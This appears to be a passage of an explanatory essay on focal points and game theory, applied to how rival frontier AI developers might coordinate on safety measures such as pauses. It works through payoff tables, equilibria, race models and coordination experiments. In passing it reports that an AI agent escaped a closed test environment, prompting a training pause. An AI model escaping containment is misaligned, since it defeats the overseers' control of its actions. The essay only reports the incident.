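# Shared scenarios as focal points for coordination among competing AI developers

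## What focal points are and why AI developers might need one

A focal point is an option that people settle on without a binding agreement because each expects the others to settle on it. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and it is now a standard part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The idea may apply to frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete, no authority sets one safety rule for all of them, and several have written that their precautions depend on what their rivals do. A widely known account of how AI will develop could in principle give them a common point at which to add safeguards or slow down, even without a treaty or contract.

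### Precautions that depend on rivals

Some precautions lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, as Google concedes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, had already described security this way, calling it a "collective-action problem". For example, a thief who finds one company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well guarded can try another company with a similar model and weaker security. The careful company has then protected its own property but done little for anyone else.

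Other precautions put a developer at a greater disadvantage when competitors do not match them. A company that stops training for three months while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

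OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

A company that wants to weaken a burdensome promise has an obvious motive for blaming its competitors, so these passages are weak evidence about what competition forces anyone to do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is somewhat stronger evidence. It says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and it asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone down. The signatories include chief executives, who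 have interests of their own, but they come from several rival firms and asked for something that could constrain their employers.

No single law covers the whole field. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September, the company was still calling for shared global standards. Until such standards exist, each developer has to decide how careful to be partly by guessing how careful the others will be.

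### Games with more than one answer

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result, or payoff, depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Some games have several equilibria. In a coordination game, each player wants their choice to fit the others'.

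Suppose two developers must each pick, without consulting each other, one of two public tests for whether a model can do AI research. If they pick the same test, people can compare their results, which is worth 10 to each developer. If they pick different tests, the results are useless. The developer choosing the row receives the first number in each cell.

| | Developer 2 picks test A | Developer 2 picks test B |
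|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 picks test A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Developer 1 picks test B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If both pick A, a developer who switches alone falls from 10 to 0, so neither wants to switch and this is an equilibrium. The same goes for B. When the choices differ, either developer could gain 10 by moving to the other's test, so the mismatched cells are not equilibria. The only other equilibrium is for each developer to toss a fair coin. They then match half the time and expect 5 each, which is worse for both than settling on either test. With a hundred equally good tests, developers choosing at random would match about once in a hundred tries.

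The payoffs alone give neither developer a reason to pick A over B. *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 2008) explains that the players have a common interest but get what they want only if they all choose the same equilibrium.

Small changes to the payoffs change the problem players face. In some of the games in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017), one match pays both players 11 and the other pays both 10, so both have a reason to choose the first. In others, one match pays 11 to the first player and 10 to the second, and the other match pays the reverse. The players still want to match, but each prefers a different match. Rival developers deciding on safety measures could face either kind of game, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners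 whatever the other does.

### Schelling's meeting places and battle lines

Schelling approached the subject by posing problems to people. In one, a man has lost his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed where to meet. He has to think about where she will expect him to expect her to go, rather than where she would like to go, and she is trying to do the same.

In another, two people must meet in New York on a given day, but they haven't agreed on a time or place and can't contact each other. The American Economic Association recounts that when Schelling informally surveyed his students, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. When two people win a prize for naming the same positive whole number, both typically choose 1, according to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, even though there are infinitely many options. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview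 that he designed the New York exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. He traced his interest in such questions to his five years in American foreign aid offices, where he worked largely on negotiations.

Grand Central works as a meeting place because it has salience, meaning that it stands out to all players from the other options, not because it is an especially good place to wait. Salience depends on the group. Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. Tourists from overseas might well converge on the Empire State Building. Schelling thought the clue could come from precedent, symmetry, geometry, or what the parties know about each other, and that nothing deeper was needed: "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

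Schelling then applied the idea to bargaining. Two people who must divide a hundred dollars without speaking, and who get nothing if their claims add up to more, tend to claim fifty each. He held that a player would accept less than an equal share if some cue pointed to an unequal division and the loss from failing to agree was large enough. He thought the same logic applied when the parties can talk. If the talks have a deadline and neither side has a privileged last word, they end with both sides making a final offer with no time for a reply, just as if they couldn't speak. If both can foresee the result of that final round, neither will accept less beforehand. This is why negotiators are drawn to round numbers, equal splits and existing borders. A negotiator who gives one up can't convincingly say where the concessions will stop.

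Limited war was Schelling's hardest case. Enemies who are killing each other's soldiers can still share an interest in keeping the war from growing. In the Second World War, the main belligerents in Europe kept poison gas off the battlefield. Some other limits, such as allowing gas only against troops or only in defense, might have made more military sense. But "no gas" was easier to settle on because the two sides didn't have to negotiate how much gas could be used, where and against whom. The fighting in Korea stayed within similar limits, including a river, a coastline and the distinction between atomic and conventional weapons. Such limits hold because they are distinctive. Once one side crosses a limit, neither can see an obvious next place to stop. Both know this beforehand, so both have a reason not to cross it.

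The examples are suggestive, but Schelling's surveys were informal, and other reasons, especially fear of retaliation, could explain why gas was not used. Later laboratory experiments confirmed that people coordinate well on salient options when their interests agree, but found that they do so much less successfully when their interests conflict.

### Common knowledge and convention

Players who have all noticed the same option may still fail to coordinate on it if they don't know that the others have noticed it. Suppose both strangers in New York have read Schelling, but each believes the other has not. Each must then guess where a person who has never heard of the problem would go, so their shared reading may not help them. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

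Building on Schelling, the philosopher David Lewis gave the notion its first full analysis in *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how a practice could be a convention if nobody had ever met to agree on it. On his account, a convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation. Almost everyone follows it, expects almost everyone else to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. A different regularity would have worked if people had followed it instead, and all of this is common knowledge.

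One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they weren't reconnected. Residents got into the habit of letting the original caller call back, though it would have worked just as well for the other person to do it.

Lewis named agreement, salience and precedent as sources of the expectations people need to coordinate. A convention can therefore start from a focal point. People choose the salient option once, their success sets a precedent, and after a few rounds they no longer need to ask what stands out. Lewis also explained how finite minds can have knowledge with infinitely many layers without working through them one by one. People share a public event, such as an announcement made to everyone in a room, and each can work out as many layers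 as they need from it.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed the 2026 employee statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

### What a focal point is not

A focal point succeeds if people choose it, even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. If a famous scenario put automated AI research in January 2028, and developers all expected one another to begin stricter testing that month as a result, the date could coordinate them even if automation came in 2031. A forecast that each company kept private would not coordinate them, even if it were accurate.

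Binding agreements and enforced rules work by changing payoffs. A party that breaks a contract owes damages, and an outside authority fines or shuts down anyone who breaks an enforced rule. A focal point changes what players expect of each other but not their payoffs. So it can help them settle on one of several equilibria, but it gives them no reason to stick to a choice if each would gain by abandoning it.

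Bosch-Domènech and Vriend found that a conspicuous option can attract players even when it is not an equilibrium, and can steer them towards nearby equilibria. They also point out that a law can create a focal point. If a public project needs only some people to contribute, a law requiring everybody to contribute may get enough of them to do so, even though some still free-ride.

AI companies' safety policies are not binding agreements with their rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's revision of its policy, Karnofsky (2026) notes that the company could always amend the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

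A more recent proposal calls for coordination but uses none of these devices. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal is therefore not an enforced rule, and because it does not say where the limit should lie, it also gives rivals no point on which their expectations could converge.

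### From a story about AI to a decision

A shared scenario is an account of how AI may develop that rival developers all know and use for planning or argument. The employee statement gives one such account, in which companies automate AI research, progress speeds up, and AI capabilities grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them. A capability milestone, such as automated AI research, is a named level of ability used to mark progress in a scenario.

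A risk threshold is a level of expected harm judged intolerable, such as a given yearly chance of a disaster that kills more than a thousand people. Developers can't measure that chance directly, so they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

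A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and on what it will do when they cross thresholds for those risks. The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework.

For a shared scenario to work as a focal point for safety, five things have to hold:

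1. The rival developers know the account.
2. Each knows that the others know it, and that the others know this in turn.
3. The account includes an event that all of them can observe.
4. A definite action goes with the event.
5. When the event comes, the developers take the action.

A scenario's fame meets the first condition, and public endorsement may meet the second. The third is harder to meet than it looks. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or if progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 it revised the wording and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Rivals also couldn't see much of the evidence, because it would be inside the company.

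OpenAI provides an example of the fourth condition. It requires sufficient safeguards before release for a system that reaches its "High" capability level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". But these actions are tied to OpenAI's own thresholds, and a rival with a different threshold or action would have to act at the same time for the two to coordinate.

On the fifth condition, Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. An accident inside one company gives that company a reason to stop, but gives its competitors no particular cue. Anthropic has gone further towards making its conduct depend on that of its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a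 strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it does. Anthropic adds that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether that condition holds.

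## When safety among rivals is a coordination problem

Whether developers act when an expected milestone arrives depends on what each would gain or lose by acting. A focal point doesn't change those payoffs, so it can help only if mutual caution is already an equilibrium.

### How sure a careful developer has to be

Suppose two developers are each about to train a new model. Each can be careful, by spending three months on safety tests first, or fast, by skipping them. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If both are fast, each gets 2, because neither has gained an advantage and an accident has become more likely. If only one is careful, it loses its customers and gets 0, while the fast one gets 3, because it leads the market but faces the extra risk.

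| | Developer 2 is careful | Developer 2 is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer 1 is fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer that switches alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 3 if both were careful, and from 2 to 0 if both were fast, so both outcomes are equilibria. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate only if sure that the others will. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

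Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful then yields 4p on average, since it yields nothing against a fast rival. Being fast yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will be careful will therefore go fast, even though it would rather they were both careful.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are five developers, and a single fast rival is enough to spoil the result for a careful one. The probability that all four rivals are careful must now be at least 2/3. If they decide independently, each must be careful with a probability of about 0.90, because 0.90 to the fourth power is about 2/3. With ten developers, the figure is about 0.96. (Economists use minimum-effort experiments to study games like this, where the least careful player determines everyone's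 result.) If the rivals instead all respond to the same public event, they will tend to be careful together or fast together, and the chance that all four are careful may be not much lower than the chance that a particular one is. A shared cue could therefore help more than separate reassurances about each rival.

A developer with no idea what its rival will do might treat the two choices as equally likely. In the two-player example, being careful is then worth 2 on average and being fast is worth 2.5. In a symmetric game like this one, game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its strategy is the better bet at even odds. Mutual speed is risk-dominant here, although both developers would get twice as much from mutual care, because a careful developer loses more by guessing wrong. A developer that is careful when its rival is fast gets 0 instead of 2, while one that is fast when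 its rival is careful gets 3 instead of 4. A scenario that favors caution therefore has to do more than make developers think their rivals might take it seriously.

The problem disappears if Developer 2 can see that Developer 1 has already committed to being careful. Developer 2 then gets 4 for being careful and 3 for being fast, so it chooses to be careful too. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that a close race is more like simultaneous play, because each developer commits to its choice before seeing the other's.

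### Five ways to make cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described in general terms when a company should cooperate on safety. A company cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Five factors make cooperation more likely. The right-hand column applies them to the example above.

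| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Both careful: 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Lone careful: 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival pays less | Lone fast: 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | Both fast: 2 becomes 1 |

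Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the confidence a careful developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Customers, courts and regulators can make these changes. For example, customers who pay more for safer products raise the rewards of cooperation, and fines reduce the gains from defecting.

A focal point affects trust but not the other four factors. Askell and colleagues note, however, that trust and incentives affect each other. If a company learns that its rival has more to gain from mutual caution, it has reason to trust that rival more. Trust can also spiral up or down, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less in return. They add that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

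Their analysis is deliberately pessimistic. They assume, without believing it, that companies care only about profit. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In some markets, later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If AI is like that, companies gain less from speed and face less pressure to cut safety.

In a race, a developer that spends less on safety moves faster, which improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's. Each cut therefore gives rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of this pressure. In the model, a leader takes more risks when it has a close competitor. The likelihood of disaster also depends on how capable the teams are, how much each would hate to see another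 win, and what they know about one another. But each developer chooses its level of safety only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint.

### When being careful never pays

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for a lone fast developer rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to reach some capability can lock in most of the market. By going fast, a developer now gets 5 rather than 4 if its rival is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival is fast. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 2, although both would have preferred 4. A focal point cannot help in a single round of this game, because both developers would go fast even if they knew the same scenario and each was certain that the other would slow down at the milestone.

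Repetition can change this. Suppose the developers face the same choice in every round and follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: be careful as long as everyone has been careful, and go fast forever after any breach. Let d stand for a developer's patience, meaning how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. A developer that keeps to the rule gets 4 + 4d + 4d² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − d). A developer that breaks it gets 5 once and 2 from then on, which adds up to 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that keeping to the rule is at least as good if

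4 ≥ 5(1 − d) + 2d, or d ≥ 1/3.

So mutual caution can last if each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That value depends on both the developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Even a developer that cared about the future as much as the present would abandon caution if it thought the race was more than two-thirds likely to end before its rival could respond.

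*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, considers this problem for two countries. Their game ends with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most or all important mental work. The report finds that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to be careful in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by going fast in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A scenario that convinced everyone that the race would end on a particular date could therefore make cooperation harder.

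Secrecy has a similar effect. If a breach stays hidden for several rounds, the developer that commits it collects 5 in each of them. The patience needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.33 to about 0.58 if the rival needs two rounds to find out, and to about 0.76 if it needs four. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related result in a model where each firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

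Repetition makes lasting care possible, but both developers always going fast is still an equilibrium. Suppose each must choose at the start between the grim trigger and always going fast, and patience is 1/2. Each developer's total is 8 if both use the trigger and 4 if both always go fast. If only one uses the trigger, it gets 2 and its rival gets 7. As in the assurance game, a developer must be at least 2/3 sure that its rival will use the trigger for the trigger to be worth choosing. If patience is 0.9, it needs to be only about 11% sure, because mutual care would benefit it over many rounds, while misjudging its rival would hurt it in only one.

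A focal point is therefore useful again, partly because it can settle what counts as a breach. The example has only two choices, but real developers can test for two weeks or ten, and can call almost any model a minor update. If one developer thinks the line is the start of a training run and another thinks it is public release, an innocent act by one will look like cheating to the other and set off the punishment. Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is unclear, companies may have no "bright line" between defecting and not defecting. A well-known milestone could supply that line, much as "no gas" did for the wartime enemies Schelling described.

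### Which game the formal models describe

The RAND report contains both games, and a single comparison decides between them. Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to get there receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that stays at baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. (The report calls the assurance game a coordination game.)

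For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 1/4. Two countries at baseline each expect 6. One that accelerates alone expects 8 minus c. If c is 1, it gains by accelerating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, it loses by accelerating, and both staying at baseline becomes an equilibrium. Both accelerating remains an equilibrium however large c is, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates bears c anyway.

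Some models imply that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a side that pauses alone always loses. The formula leaves out any disaster that would hurt both sides, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while the harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. That may describe how governments think, but it means the prisoner's dilemma follows from an assumption about which dangers count.

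Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a shared disaster and concludes that it won't deter anyone. In this model, the race has already begun, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe caused by the winner harms both sides equally. Waiting offers no protection, so the harm counts equally against waiting and deploying and doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Making developers liable for harm or having them share the prize could eliminate this region.

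This argument depends on expecting the rival to be fast, as the assurance game shows. If a worse disaster lowers both developers' payoffs by 3 whenever at least one of them is fast, then against a fast rival, being fast yields −1 and being careful yields −3. The gap is still 2, so the added loss cancels out, as Tan holds. But against a careful rival, being careful still yields 4, while being fast yields 0 instead of 3. To be careful itself, a developer now needs 1/3 confidence that its rival will be careful, down from 2/3. So a worse disaster doesn't deter a developer that is certain its rival will race, but it makes restraint more attractive to one that isn't. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and a focal point would have to change that expectation.

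*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers the ground between these positions. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of their top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing, with two cutoffs:

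- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing here means keeping capabilities from running ahead of safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestricted racing is not.

A focal point could matter in the zone where both equilibria exist, which has a width of (1 − g)β. The zone is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, and narrower when safety research moves fast. In one worked case inside the zone, both firms would prefer pacing, but a leader facing a rival that never slows down keeps racing because slowing down would earn it about 1.5% less (0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once).

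*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three-part pattern. When players must always be safe or always be unsafe, unsafe development is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5%, safe development is the only one above 92.1%, and both are equilibria in between. The paper's payoffs also imply that safe development becomes risk-dominant at a maximum risk of about 66%. At 60%, a player would need to be about 68% sure that its rival will be safe before choosing safety itself, and at 80% only about 19% sure. These percentages depend on the size of the prizes in the experiment, so they don't carry over to real companies. The disaster in this game strikes only the unsafe player, which explains why a high enough risk rules out mutual racing here but never does in the RAND model.

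Other recent models mostly add factors that can shift the incentives between racing and cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives one country a head start and argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, greater technological uncertainty makes racing less useful because extra speed has less effect on who wins. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience, the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. These models give fairly similar conditions under which safety would be a coordination problem, but they can't establish that it is one because none of them measures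 an actual company's payoffs.

### Which game the developers are in

Whether safety is a coordination problem may depend on the safety measure. Choosing a common test is close to pure coordination, but preparing for AI accidents may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that everyone benefits from such preparation while a few bear its cost, so each has a reason to leave it to others. The paper proposes a public registry of what each organisation would do in given scenarios, possibly with bonds that an organisation would forfeit if it failed to act. The registry would change what organisations expect of one another, and adding bonds would also change their payoffs.

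Slowing down is the hardest case. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Several companies have also put in writing that some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

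But these statements fit a prisoner's dilemma almost as well, since players in that game also prefer mutual care to mutual speed and can sincerely say so. The games differ in whether a company would keep to a pause if it could break it unnoticed, and nobody has seen a frontier developer face that choice. Amodei also said that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and a player in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to worry about enforcement. In a coordination game, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, agreements generally enforce themselves because a party that deviates hurts itself. Even then, a company might want inspections to be more confident in its rivals.

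Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the fullest case that countries racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. People who favor such a race believe that superintelligence would overpower any military. Katzke and Futerman reply that such power would also put the country that built it in mortal danger, because the technology could provoke a war, escape control, or let a few people end democracy at home. On that view, a country would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. Because mutual restraint would be so much better than a race, the country could hold back with only fairly modest confidence in its rival and imperfect inspections. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the argument that "if we don't build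 it, they will".

The argument is weaker for companies than for countries. A company might lose far less than a country by coming second, but it might also count only its own losses from a disaster, or think a disaster is unlikely. In *Racing to Ruin*, where the danger grows with the technology, a firm prefers to keep developing regardless of what its rival does as long as the risk is low compared with the profits. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops. The same companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma this year and an assurance game later. If a milestone for stopping came too early, each company would still gain by continuing.

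Some developers may think that winning is worth the risk. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that wants above all to survive will build. Its choice still depends on trust, because it would hold back if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

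A single developer that would race even against a careful rival is enough to undo the equilibrium. Suppose Developer 1 would get 5 for being fast alone, while Developer 2 would get only 3. Developer 1 goes fast whatever Developer 2 does. Developer 2 foresees this and goes fast too, although it would have been careful alongside a careful rival. Suspicion can have the same effect. In the two-player example, Developer 2 goes fast if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is determined to race. With five developers, the threshold falls to about one in ten for each rival.

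*Racing to Ruin* models a fuller version of this problem, in which a firm can stop for good but can't be sure that its rival would ever do the same. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, so a shared expectation about when to stop could determine which one occurs. Fudenberg and Koh also find that making firms more transparent can backfire at this middle level of trust. If each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, and the equilibrium in which both stop at once can break down. That equilibrium returns only if detection becomes even faster.

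## How well people coordinate when their interests differ

Two developers that would both rather be careful still have to settle on the same milestone for starting stricter safeguards, and the possible milestones may not suit them equally. A company in the lead may want a later one than a company behind it. Schelling expected a conspicuous option to settle such disputes. Economists have tested this with labels, which are names, colors or positions that make an option stand out without changing its payoff. For AI developers, a milestone's appearance in a famous scenario would be a label of this kind.

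### Matching when interests agree

If many people in a survey name the rose as their flower, they may be thinking about what others will say, or they may just like roses. To separate these explanations, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared what people picked freely with what they picked when trying to match a partner. If shared taste were the whole explanation, people would agree equally often in both cases. Other researchers have since repeated and extended this work, and a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, concludes that people easily find focal points when every match pays all players the same.

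These experiments usually measure success by the match rate, the chance that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If 90% of a large group choose one option and 10% choose another, the match rate is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

### What ten cents can do

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether labels still help people coordinate when each player prefers a different outcome. In the Chicago skyscraper game, people chose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building. In the equal version, each player would get $100 if both chose the same building. In the unequal versions, one player would get slightly more if they matched on the Sears Tower, and the other slightly more if they matched on the AT&T Building. The money was imaginary, and the instructions, in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is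 Limited"*, asked people what they would do if they were playing against a University of Chicago student.

The three researchers then had students play for real money, anonymously and in class, with the abstract labels X and Y. The table shows the choices reported in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) and the match rates those choices imply. Player 1's payoff comes first, and the salient option is the Sears Tower or X.

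| Both choose the salient option | Both choose the other option | Player 1 chose salient | Player 2 chose salient | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears: $100, $100 | AT&T: $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears: $100, $101 | AT&T: $101, $100 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears: $100, $110 | AT&T: $110, $100 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X: $5, $5 | Y: $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X: $5, $5.10 | Y: $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
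| X: $5, $6 | Y: $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X: $5, $10 | Y: $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs lowered the match rate from 64% to 38%, well below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Most players chose the option that paid their partner more, so they often failed to match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players chose the option that paid themselves more, which also led to mismatches.

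### Two accounts of the reasoning

Economists have two main explanations of how people try to match each other's choices. One, the level-k account, is that people start by guessing what an unthinking (level-0) player would do and reason from there. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Most people seem to stop after one to three steps.

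*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) applies this account to a game with options A and B. Player 1 gets £5 if both choose A and £6 if both choose B, and player 2 gets the reverse. Suppose that 52% of the time, level-0 players choose the option that pays them more.

1. A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose A with a probability of 0.52. Choosing A is then worth 5 × 0.52 = £2.60, and choosing B is worth 6 × 0.48 = £2.88. Player 1 chooses B.
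2. By the same reasoning, a level-1 player 2 chooses A.
3. A level-2 player 1 expects player 2 to choose A, and so chooses A. A level-2 player 2 chooses B.
4. Two players therefore match only if one is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If 70% of players are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the match rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

The same arithmetic explains the failures in which both players give way. If the larger payoff is £5.10 instead of £6, choosing B is worth only 5.10 × 0.48 = £2.45, so a level-1 player 1 gives way and chooses A. With a smaller payoff of 5 and a larger payoff of h, level-1 players give way if they think their partner will insist with a probability above h/(5 + h). That cutoff is 0.505 when h is 5.10, 0.545 when h is 6 and 0.667 when h is 10. Any probability between 0.505 and 0.545 therefore reproduces the switch from giving way to insisting in the X and Y games.

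In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would work best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. In the £5 and £6 game, the players never match if both follow "choose what pays me more" or both follow "choose what pays my partner more". If both toss a coin, they match half the time and earn £2.75 each on average. If both follow "choose the letter that comes first", they always match, and player 1 earns £5 and player 2 earns £6. Two team reasoners would therefore both choose A every time, even though player 1 earns £1 less than player 2.

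When Parravano and Poulsen ran this game, 50% of the students in player 1's role and 42% of those in player 2's role chose A. The match rate was 50%, which is much closer to the level-k figure than to the 100% that team reasoning implies. But this version of level-k assumes that level-0 players consult the label only when the payoffs are equal, so it predicts that a label has no effect once interests differ at all. Some of the bargaining experiments described below contradict that prediction.

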